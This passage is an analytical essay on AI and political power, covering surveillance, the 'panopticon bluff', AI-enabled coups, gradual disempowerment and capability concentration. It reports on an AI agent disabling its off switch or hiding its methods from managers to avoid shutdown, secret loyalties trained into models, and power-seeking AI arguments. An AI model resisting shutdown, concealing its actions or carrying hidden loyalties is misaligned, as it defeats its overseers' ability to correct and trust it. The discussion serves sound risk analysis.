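Cheap monitoring would make society much more legible to the state, in Scott's sense. Bullock and colleagues give the example of electronic payments, which made it easier for governments to see economic activity and helped suppress black markets in countries such as India. They expect AI to lead governments to enforce existing laws more strictly and to monitor parts of life they previously left alone. The extreme case is "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes every breach of every law.

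Their example is the rolling stop, in which a driver at an empty junction slows down for a stop sign without quite stopping. Many drivers do this, and although it is illegal, it is rarely punished. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall driver-assistance software that did the same thing. Tesla had programmed the behavior as a feature, though Bullock and his co-authors say the software picked it up from human drivers. If anything, this makes the example better, because a regulator can forbid every instance of a software violation at once. Doing the same to human drivers would take a camera at every junction and software to analyze the footage.

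Legislators often set penalties on the assumption that most offenders will get away with it. If police catch one offence in a hundred, a $200 fine costs offenders an average of $2 per offence. Perfect enforcement would raise that to $200 without any change in the law. Some laws also change because people break them. Sex between men was a crime in England and Wales until 1967, and a state that had caught every offender would have imprisoned many of the people who later showed that the law was cruel.

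Bullock and his co-authors suggest that automation could help by exposing bad laws and pushing legislatures to repair them. This seems plausible in a democracy. Several American states, for example, restricted or banned traffic cameras after drivers objected. In a dictatorship, selective enforcement seems more dangerous than perfect enforcement, because a government with a record of everyone's minor offences can prosecute any critic for something they really did.

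### Chilling effects

Surveillance can change behaviour even if the government punishes nobody. Schneier asserts that people who know they are being watched conform and censor themselves. In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism had fallen abruptly after Snowden's disclosures. Reading those articles was legal, so some people were probably avoiding attention, although their motives can't be established from page views alone.

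The Stasi's effects lasted much longer. Its district offices ran their own territories and recruited informers at very different rates. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, therefore compared otherwise similar counties on either side of district borders after reunification. Where the density of informers was one standard deviation higher (a little over a third of the average), trust in strangers was 0.1 of a standard deviation lower. People there earned about €84 less a month, spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed, took less interest in politics and were less inclined to vote.

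It is unclear how much of this would apply to surveillance by machines. East Germans could never be sure which friends or colleagues were informers, an obvious reason to trust people less. A microphone in a lamp-post gives nobody a reason to suspect a neighbour, but it might damage trust in government as much as informers did.

A government can also frighten people with a surveillance system that barely works. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates behave because one guard could be watching any of them at any moment. Anastasopoulos and Lian think the bluff is fragile, because people who hide their grievances may reveal them all at once when the system visibly fails. This argument was stronger when no agency could process what it collected. At the prices above, a government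 can afford to have a model read nearly everything, so less of the threat is a bluff.

### False alarms

The main argument in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* is statistical. Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which it flags them. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents but also leads the police to harass more innocent people. Because real opponents are rare, even a very accurate system will mostly flag the wrong people.

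Suppose a population of 10 million includes 1,000 real targets. A test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 99% of the targets and ignore 99% of everyone else.

- Targets flagged: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
- Others flagged: 0.01 × 9,999,000 = 99,990
- Share of flags that are right: 990 ÷ 100,980, or about 1%

If an officer needed half an hour to check each flag, one round of checks would take more than 6,300 working days. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that the perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach" and that no amount of processing power can change this.

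That conclusion is too strong. With a specificity of 99.99%, the same test would wrongly flag about 1,000 people, and half of its flags would be right. The state can also use several tests in sequence. A language model could read 100,000 tokens about each person flagged by the original test for about $10,000 in total. If the model were as accurate as that test and its errors were unrelated to the test's errors, 980 targets and 1,000 others would remain. A third review of the same kind would leave 970 targets and 10 others.

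In practice the errors will be related. For example, two models that miss sarcasm will flag the same jokes. If the second review cleared only half of the innocent people, just 2% of the remaining flags would be right. An agency also has to find out whether its tests are accurate. This is easy when the task is identifying a wanted man in a photograph, but almost impossible when it is predicting whether a student will become a dissident, especially if the agency arrests her first. Anastasopoulos and Lian similarly accept that AI is good at identifying known people but doubt that it can pick out unknown threats.

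A repressive state may tolerate errors. In 1937 the Soviet leadership gave each region quotas for arrests and executions, which officials could meet only by arresting many innocent people. If a ruler mainly wants to frighten the population, punishing people who were wrongly flagged works almost as well as punishing real opponents. Errors also matter less if a flag leads only to a warning call or a refused train ticket.

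Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that people learn from arbitrary punishment that obedience won't keep them safe. They cite the November 2022 protests against China's covid controls. Months earlier, local officials in Henan had reportedly changed bank depositors' health codes to red to keep them from protesting. But the November protesters were mainly angry about lockdowns, and the authorities later detained some of them. The episode shows that surveillance can't always prevent a protest, but it is much weaker evidence that false positives endanger a regime.

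### Monitoring everyone to stop a few

Even a government that respects dissent might decide it needs mass surveillance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials and large facilities, so they were not a black ball. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made them at home.

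Among billions of people, a few would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. Bostrom concludes that a civilisation could survive this kind of black ball only if it could stop people anywhere in the world before they acted. He describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He recognises that a tyrant could use such a system, and he presents it as something a vulnerable world might need, not as a policy for today.

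If AI reduces the number of people needed for an attack, as Hammond predicts, governments would have a similar motive on a smaller scale. His account of the US response to September 2001 suggests that they would act on it.

One objection is that surveillance would have to be almost flawless. If 10 million people could each cause a catastrophe, and one in a million of them tried each year, there would be ten attempts a year. A system that stopped 99% of them would still let through one catastrophe per decade on average. A single country that refused to take part could also shelter attackers.

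Controlling materials may work better than monitoring people. Governments restrict uranium and inspect the facilities that enrich it, and they could require companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. Better vaccines and air filters would help protect people regardless of who the attacker was. These measures fail only if the dangerous technology needs nothing scarce and has no defence, and nobody has shown that any existing technology meets both conditions.

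The panopticon is also dangerous because a government that could stop every secret plot could stop every attempt to remove it, so one bad ruler might keep power indefinitely. Bostrom's argument justifies universal surveillance only if the black ball is more likely, or worse, than permanent tyranny, and there are no good estimates of either.

### What dictators cannot find out

Rulers who jail their critics have trouble learning what is going wrong. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI could make this worse. Autocracies suppress much of the feedback that democracies get from elections, newspapers and protests, and rely on numbers that officials have reasons to falsify. China had built an online system for reporting new diseases, but when a doctor in Wuhan raised the alarm about a SARS-like illness, local authorities punished him and kept telling Beijing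 that there were no new cases.

If a government trains AI on records that officials have slanted to fit the ruler's assumptions, the AI's output will repeat those assumptions and look like objective data. Software that learns from arrest records, for example, will send police to the groups they already suspect, and the resulting arrests will seem to confirm the suspicion. Democracies have this problem too, but their citizens can complain about it in public with less risk.

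In Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell later supported the argument with an AI experiment that the political scientist Eddie Yang had run on Chinese censorship data. Yang's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that AI became less accurate at censorship as earlier repression increased, because frightened people had left less useful information in the training data. Accuracy fell furthest during crises, when people said what they really thought, and more data didn't easily solve the problem. A later version of the abstract, in Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this an "authoritarian data problem".

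*China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) also argues that repression and coded language deprive censors of useful training data. *The party’s AI* (2025), a report from the Australian think tank ASPI, emphasises what China has achieved. It uses tests of language models, procurement documents and job advertisements to show that China is automating censorship and paying private companies to improve it. The two views are compatible, since procurement documents show what a government wants to buy but are weak evidence of how well the technology works.

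Language models may have weakened Yang's result since then. A censorship system that uses a model trained on the uncensored internet doesn't depend only on what frightened citizens write, and it can probably recognise coded complaints that a list of banned words would miss.

The information problem also affects governing more than it affects repression. A ruler can be badly wrong about the economy or a foreign war and still know the names of his opponents. The Stasi reported on public discontent throughout the 1980s, but the party leadership mostly ignored the reports. The regime fell in 1989, when its secret police was larger than ever, which suggests that more information would not have saved it.

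AI might even help dictators make better decisions. *Why did Putin invade Ukraine?*, a University of Chicago working paper, models a dictator who responds to rising personal danger by choosing loyal subordinates over competent ones, and so makes worse decisions. An AI adviser could in principle be both loyal and competent. Mass spying could also reveal what people say at home, which no official survey in a dictatorship can. The spying would fail if people learned to keep quiet at home too, and the adviser would fail if its developers trained it to flatter the ruler, which I would guess they will be strongly tempted to do.

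Even a well-informed ruler needs people to carry out orders. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because police and soldiers can shirk or defect. Iran used cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, yet many women continued to defy it, and in January 2026 the government put down mass protests with guns. The need for human enforcers still seriously limits surveillance states, and will continue to do so unless machines can replace the police.

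### Encryption and other privacy technology

End-to-end encryption directly counters cheap listening. The phones in a conversation agree on a secret key that the messaging company never holds, so the company can deliver the messages but can't read them. Someone who taps the line gets only scrambled data. To read the messages, an agency has to break into one of the phones. Hacking phones one at a time costs far more than the less than a cent a model needs to read a person's daily speech in the example above. Encryption therefore protects the general population much better than it protects a suspect an agency badly wants to catch.

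AI could also reduce the cost of hacking. Bullock and colleagues mention an AI agent that found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software. Software companies can use the same ability to find and fix flaws first, so the effect on hacking may depend on how quickly people install updates.

Encryption usually doesn't hide who contacted whom, and it does nothing about street cameras or card payments. In Ball's scenario, the FBI gets into encrypted chat groups by running hundreds of AI personas that befriend activists over several months, each doing a job for which the Stasi needed a human informer.

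Governments can restrict encryption too. China blocks several encrypted messaging services. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British users after the British government reportedly demanded access to those backups.

Other privacy tools let people reveal one fact without revealing the rest. A customer can prove that she is over 18 without giving her name or date of birth, and a DNA company can check an order against a list of dangerous sequences without disclosing the order. Such methods could provide some of the security that Bostrom wants with much less surveillance. Bullock and his co-authors would allow the authorities to override privacy protections in narrow, well-defined circumstances, but a future government could expand those circumstances. Olvera cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who wants governments to speed up the development of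 privacy technology relative to surveillance technology. One country can do this without a treaty, though dictators have little reason to do so.

### AI in the hands of citizens

Citizens can use AI too, which is one reason to doubt that it favours autocracies as one-sidedly as people often assume. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) reject that assumption in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*. The political scientist Molly Roberts makes a similar point in an interview with Truex in *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*. She says many people expected social media to spread democracy, but protesters used it to organise and governments used it to repress. She expects both groups to use AI in these ways too.

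Citizens can use AI to monitor the state. *The party's AI* describes Chinese censorship using documents that Chinese agencies and companies published themselves, and language models make such documents much cheaper to search. In democracies, the findings can lead to lawsuits or lost elections. A bystander's 2020 video of George Floyd's death helped convict the police officer who killed him. Citizens of a dictatorship may gather equally good evidence but have no court that will hear it.

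People can also use AI to hide. Bullock and colleagues expect it to help people create synthetic identities and financial arrangements that outsiders can't follow, and billions of AI agents acting for their users could generate so many records that the useful ones are hard to find. Criminals would benefit as well as dissidents. But the state has the advantage, because it can force companies to hand over data and require people to identify themselves before they buy a phone. It can also store data it can't yet interpret, so a dissident who fools today's software may be identified later with a better model.

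## Arguments that people lose control, and the replies

Even governments that spied on everyone needed people to staff the police, run the ministries and pay taxes. People who fear a loss of control worry that AI could fill these roles instead. Power could then pass to the AI systems themselves or to a few people who command them, or institutions could keep running with little human influence and no one in particular in charge. These outcomes have different causes, and a remedy for one can make another more likely.

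### AI systems that act against their operators

The theoretical argument is that an AI system can reach almost any goal more easily with more money and computing power, and is less likely to reach it if someone switches the system off or changes its goal. Unless its goal already matches what its operators want, a system that plans well therefore has a reason to gather resources and avoid correction, even if nobody designed it to seek power. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom brought it to a wide audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

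Suppose a company trains an AI agent to close as many customer complaints as possible. Left alone, the agent would close 1,000 in a week, but a 10% chance that managers will dislike its methods and switch it off on the first morning cuts its expected total to 900. If disabling the switch takes as long as closing ten complaints, the agent can raise that total to 990 by disabling it. The company could penalise the agent for touching the switch, but it would also have to anticipate other ways to avoid a shutdown, such as hiding the methods from the managers.

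The calculation gives this result because the agent pursues a single number and is certain that the number is what matters. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyses an agent that is unsure what its operator wants. This agent can gain by leaving the switch alone, because an operator who reaches for it probably knows that the agent is about to do something bad. The benefit shrinks as the agent becomes more certain, or if the operator often makes mistakes. Today's language models also differ from the complaint-closing agent in that they learn from human writing and from people's ratings of their answers. It is an open question whether further training will make them behave like that agent. Agents have exceeded their authority in tests and in real incidents, but these cases fall far short of a sustained attempt to gain power.

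In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first circulated in 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the argument into conditions and estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier ones hold.

| Condition, by 2070 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans strategically and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% |
| Developers have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
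| Building a version that never seeks power against its operators' wishes is much harder than building one that only looks safe enough to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Someone who now regards the first two conditions as certain would get 10%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The third and fifth conditions are the most disputed. Setting both to 80% gives 22%, and setting both to 20% gives just over 1%. The numbers are one philosopher's guesses, so they are more useful for finding where two people disagree than for prediction.

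Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is fairly optimistic about this danger in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks developers can manage it through better training, research into the inner workings of models, public disclosure of bad behaviour, and regulation. He worries most about the least careful developers, who also lobby hardest against rules.

### Coups with few accomplices

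*AI-enabled coups* (2025) argues that even perfectly obedient AI would be dangerous if its operators wanted to overthrow a government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the paper for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson discusses it in an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), which starts with how people stage coups without AI.

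Leaders who try to seize power have needed a lot of help. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, and enough lawmakers got into the building to vote to lift martial law within three hours of the declaration. One commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed.

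The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will expose it. If it needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. With ten people, it is about 90%. Soldiers do not decide independently, though. The political scientist Naunihal Singh has argued that they mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, which is why plotters rush to seize the television station. A coup can therefore succeed even when many soldiers dislike it, so the need for cooperation is a weaker safeguard than the calculation implies.

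Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways AI could remove even that safeguard. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could train a secret loyalty into a model that passes the army's security tests and acts on that loyalty only once the army depends on it. Or a handful of people could have exclusive use of AI that is far better than any human at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and use it to gain power until nobody can stop them. Davidson and his co-authors think this could happen in established democracies, where military coups are now very rare.

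Amodei similarly argues that autocrats today are limited by how cruel the people who carry out their orders are willing to be, and that AI would remove this limit. He fears that too few people, or "fingers on the button", would be needed to operate an army of drones. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, followed by democracies with strong AI industries, other undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies such as his own. He places companies last partly because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

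Readers have reason to be cautious about his argument because he runs Anthropic. His first remedy is to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* criticizes him for treating the commercial race as inevitable when leaders like him choose to take part in it. Neither point refutes the argument about soldiers, which Davidson and his co-authors also make, and they don't run an AI company.

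The best reason to doubt an early coup of this kind is that, to replace its soldiers, a government would need machines that can hold a street, guard a building and arrest people, and others to repair and refuel them. Buying such a force would take years and a large budget, which a legislature could refuse. The secret loyalty would cost less, but it depends on the army handing lethal systems to a model it can't fully inspect, and on the loyalty surviving every later round of training.

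A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* rejects the premise that the plotters would stay in charge. People who use AI to seize power have to trust it to carry out the seizure, and they can't easily use other people to keep it under control at the same time. If its goals differ from theirs, the AI may end up in power instead of them. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but the result would be no better for anyone else.

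AI could even make coups harder. A frightened conscript may obey an illegal order, but a model that reliably refuses such orders would refuse in every tank it controls. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build in rules against obeying illegal orders and have outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. But whoever can retrain the model can remove the refusal, so control over retraining would become as important as command of the army is now.

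### States that stop needing their citizens

In the gradual version, nobody plots anything and the AI does what its operators ask. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments currently serve people reasonably well. They attribute this partly to deliberate control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly to these systems' need for human labour. If AI replaces that labour, the need for it disappears and deliberate control weakens.

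The economic half of the argument is that people can make the economy produce what they want because they have money, and most of them have money because they work. Wages and other payments for labour equal about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. If companies stop hiring, spending power moves to whoever owns the machines.

Governments depend on people in several ways. Most raise much of their revenue by taxing citizens, so they benefit when citizens are educated and productive. They recruit soldiers and police from the population, so they can't abuse it too badly without risking mutiny. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace people in all of these roles because it will be cheaper and more predictable, and because countries that refuse to use it will fall behind those that do.

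Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer and safer than ever, with less crime, less petty corruption and regular elections, while politicians follow AI advice on laws that only other AI systems can check. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and governments regard people as a nuisance. Kulveit and his co-authors think this could end in human extinction because human life requires a lot of resources.

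The early stages of relative disempowerment are hard to distinguish from success. People hope that AI in government will bring lower crime and better services, so these improvements cannot also count as evidence that citizens are losing power. The paper proposes measures that could distinguish the two, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, but there is no agreed level at which any of them becomes dangerous. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) presents a simulation in which human institutions pass the point of recovery after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions. But the simulation assumes the feedback loops that produce this decline, so its timelines are not evidence that the decline will happen.

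### Soldiers, taxes and the vote

The argument's historical support comes mainly from the sociologist Charles Tilly. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he argued that European rulers needed men and money for war and had to bargain with the people who could supply them. These bargains produced parliaments, courts and rights. Kulveit and colleagues extend this to education, which governments provided because they wanted capable workers and soldiers. They say that investment in schools and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies about two generations later.

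The historical evidence for this theory is mixed. The Soviet Union needed the labour of nearly all its adults and conscripted millions of them, yet it held no competitive national elections until 1989, so a state's dependence on its people is not enough to produce democracy. It may not be necessary for keeping democracy either. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and Britain more than a decade earlier, without any obvious loss of voting rights, though both still needed volunteers.

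Research on schools also poses a problem for the theory. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, who found that European and Latin American governments often expanded primary education after civil conflict because they wanted to teach obedience. These governments were responding to their dependence on the population, but they aimed to control people more than to benefit them.

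Retired people are perhaps the best counterexample. Most do no paid work, and the state pays them more than it collects from them, yet politicians court them because they vote. In nearly every year since 2011, the British government has raised the state pension by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%. But pensioners are a minority in a country that still needs its workers, and those workers expect to retire one day. Nobody has seen how politicians treat an electorate made up almost entirely of people whose work they don't need.

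### Oil states and Norway

The closest thing to such a country is a rentier state, which lives on income from a source such as oil and needs little from its citizens. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in *The Rentier State* (1987). A government that collects few taxes faces less pressure to explain how it spends them, and it can use the oil money to keep the army and powerful families loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to behave the same way.

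Researchers disagree about how much oil wealth weakens democracy. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters were less democratic than otherwise similar countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that older differences between the countries might explain the gap. They followed individual countries over many decades, some from as early as 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make a country less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to keep most of the profit. If they are right, the important question about AI is how much of its profit will go to governments.

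Norway is the usual counterexample. Oil companies found the Ekofisk field in 1969, and the state's oil fund has since grown to about $2 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Withdrawals from the fund cover roughly a fifth or more of government spending, yet Norway remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. When the oil was found, Norway had honest courts, strong trade unions and more than fifty years of universal suffrage. This suggests that a windfall does much less damage to a country that already has good institutions, which is encouraging for today's rich democracies.

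But Norway is a weak test, because Norwegians have remained useful to their state. Most adults have jobs, they pay high taxes on their wages and purchases, and some do military service. Timor-Leste is a harder test, because its government has drawn most of its budget from an oil and gas fund since independence in 2002, more than 80% in many years. Power has still changed hands repeatedly through elections. But even there, the state needed its soldiers. In 2006 the army dismissed nearly 600 who had gone on strike, and the violence that followed forced the prime minister to resign.

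Oil states can show what happens when a government no longer needs taxes from its citizens, but they still need soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders. A government with advanced AI might not need those people either, and in that respect the analogy probably understates the danger. It may overstate the danger for countries that already have strong courts and long experience of elections when they reach this stage.

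### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that AI will take over all this work quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting organisations to adopt them, which requires those organisations to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around the new motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, and most slowly where mistakes can kill people.

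One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate when its developer tested it, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Experiences like this make organisations cautious. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their products under control. In driverless cars, for example, Waymo outlasted Cruise, which was less careful.

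Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control an AI system without being cleverer than it. Engineers already limit what software can access, monitor it, and build in circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of this kind of supervision. Under such controls, the complaint-closing agent would have no access to its own off switch, and its managers would test it on minor complaints before trusting it with anything important.

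Amodei accepts that some large companies will need years to adopt AI, but he thinks this delay only postpones AI's effects. He says that businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, and that new companies with few employees can replace established ones that are too slow. For now, Naam's figures on real research tasks support the view that change will be slower. Neither side can yet cite a country where AI has taken over a large part of the state's work.

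Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about everything, their case is strongest against the fear that AI systems will escape their operators. It is weaker against the fear of a coup, because a plotter wants AI that stays under control. Slow adoption would delay gradual disempowerment and give voters time to respond, but it wouldn't change where the process leads. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list concentration of power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology.

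### AI systems that check one another

Another reply is that no single AI system will be able to take over, because there will be many systems with different owners. A bank could have one company's model review the work of another's. Citizens could have their own AI advisers, which would help them understand a 2,000-page bill and object to it in time. An army with several suppliers would be safer from a secret loyalty in one supplier's model.

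Amodei replies that a defence of this kind needs AI about as powerful as the attacker's. He worries that whoever leads will use each generation of AI to build the next and pull further ahead. Even a stable balance might protect only governments. If several autocracies had equally good AI, none could conquer the others, but each could still repress its own people, who would have nothing comparable. Models might also fail together, since developers train them on similar data, or cooperate when their owners expect them to compete.

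Competition contributes to gradual disempowerment. Even if their AI is perfectly obedient, two companies still compete on cost, and the one that keeps more human staff will tend to lose. Rival armies face the same pressure. Breaking up an AI monopoly makes a coup harder, but it may also lead businesses and ministries to replace people sooner. People who write about either danger seldom mention this trade-off, though it affects almost every proposal for regulating the industry.

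### Votes that do not depend on usefulness

People in democracies do not need a job to vote, and courts enforce contracts for people who have never worked. Citizens who saw that they were losing economic power could use these rights to protect themselves while they still had them. They could require a human signature on arrests, reserve certain offices for people, or ban the army from replacing its soldiers with machines. On this view, being useful may have helped people win the vote, but they no longer need to be useful to keep it.

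Kulveit and colleagues think that formal rights would survive but lose most of their practical effect. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did with their profits for decades, and voters who get their news and advice from AI may not notice what they are losing. Amodei also fears that a few very rich people will control policy. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP at its height, and Amodei estimates that Elon Musk's, at roughly $700 billion, already exceeds that share.

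The tobacco example also supports the optimists. The industry had money, good lawyers and a product that millions of voters craved, yet governments eventually taxed it heavily, banned most of its advertising and prohibited smoking in restaurants. That took several decades, during which millions of people died. Elections seem able to correct this kind of problem when the harm is visible and the remedy does not put the whole country at a disadvantage. Gradual disempowerment might meet neither condition, since the harm is hard to see and a country that limits AI on its own could fall behind its rivals.

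### Taxing the use of AI

If wages shrink, so do the taxes on them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base shrinks in response to taxation. If α is 0.4, roughly the current American figure, and ε is assumed to be 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP. If α rises to 0.9, the maximum falls to under 10%.

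Irwin and colleagues propose replacing some of the lost revenue with a surcharge on the tokens AI companies sell. At a 10% rate, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it charged a customer. The tax would apply only to final consumers' use, so that it wasn't charged again each time one business sold to another. Governments would collect it where the customer is, so countries without an AI industry would share in the revenue. The cloud company that runs the model would verify the token count. If it couldn't, it would apply an average rate, and auditors would inspect the system as a last resort.

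The scheme has practical problems, some of which are discussed in the proposal itself. People who run open-weight models on their own computers buy no tokens, so they wouldn't pay the tax. The tax could also discourage innovation, and the countries where the leading companies are based might block it. It could also raise too little money. Amodei imagines AI companies, chip makers and related businesses one day earning about $3 trillion a year. Even if the United States could tax all of it at 10%, it would get $300 billion, about 7% of what federal income and payroll taxes raised in 2024. Replacing the taxes on labour would take a much higher rate or a much larger industry.

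A government funded by token taxes would also be a rentier state. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution makes citizens dependent on the state as the state stops depending on them, and they regard taxes on AI as a stopgap. Amodei supports progressive taxation but also sees it as a way to gain time. Irwin and colleagues reply that governments should pass the tax early, while they still have reasons to look after their citizens. That would help only if later governments found the law hard to repeal.

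Giving people a share of the wealth directly might protect them better, because they would receive it as owners. But owners can also lose power. Kulveit and his co-authors cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost its dominance to entrepreneurs. Alaska has tried a modest version of shared ownership, paying every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Two years later Alaskans elected a governor who promised to restore it in full, but the legislature has mostly paid less than the old formula would require.

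## How concentrated AI capability is

Someone who plans to seize power through exclusive access to AI, or a company that hopes to dictate to governments, needs systems that nobody else can match. Most public estimates of how close anyone is to that position come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, chips and spending. According to its data, many developers have good models, but a few companies own most of the hardware.

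### Who leads, and for how long

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026. These models kept the lead for a median of about seven weeks, and none kept it for 100 days.

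That count exaggerates the competition because it includes times when a company overtook its own model and so kept the lead. Epoch AI also lists the developer and release date of each record-setting model, and adding up the days each company held the record gives a different result.

| Company | Days in the lead, 29 February 2024 to 9 June 2026 | Share | Longest unbroken lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 668 | 80% | 216 days |
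| Anthropic | 124 | 15% | 84 days |
| Google | 39 | 5% | 23 days |

The lead has passed among three companies nine times, but mostly because OpenAI lost it for a few weeks and then regained it. Some changes are also within the margin of error. On 9 June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point, but the 90% confidence interval for each score is about six points wide. In another edition of the same index, GPT-5.5 Pro is still slightly ahead.

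The field behind the leaders is more crowded. By early August 2026, at least ten developers had released a model that scored 150 points or more, the score that had put GPT-5 first in the world a year earlier. Six were American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Thinking Machines) and four Chinese (Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai). A company could therefore keep year-old capabilities from a government only if at least nine others did the same, some of them in a rival country. But a government on bad terms with both Washington and Beijing would have much less choice.

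### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, and its developer can't switch it off. Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025.

Epoch measures the lag on a given day by taking the best open-weight model available and finding the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had become the first model to pass that score on 18 November 2025, so by the scores alone Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

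Epoch's main estimate is more generous to open models than this. Epoch recalculates the scores many times on random resamples of the benchmark results and counts an open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of them. If the open model's actual score has to be higher, the average lag rises from four months to six. Six months is probably closer to what most people mean by the lag, because the average gap in score was 8 points, which the frontier takes about seven months to gain at its recent pace of 14 points a year.

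Even six months may understate how far open-weight models lag, because their developers seem to tune them harder for public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The test set-up also matters. The newsletter Interconnects points out that the standard tests run models in a simple loop, not in the coding products that developers train them to work with.

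The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyberattacks, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months. Together, these figures suggest that open models are between four months and a year behind, but they don't settle whether the gap is growing.

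### What an old capability costs

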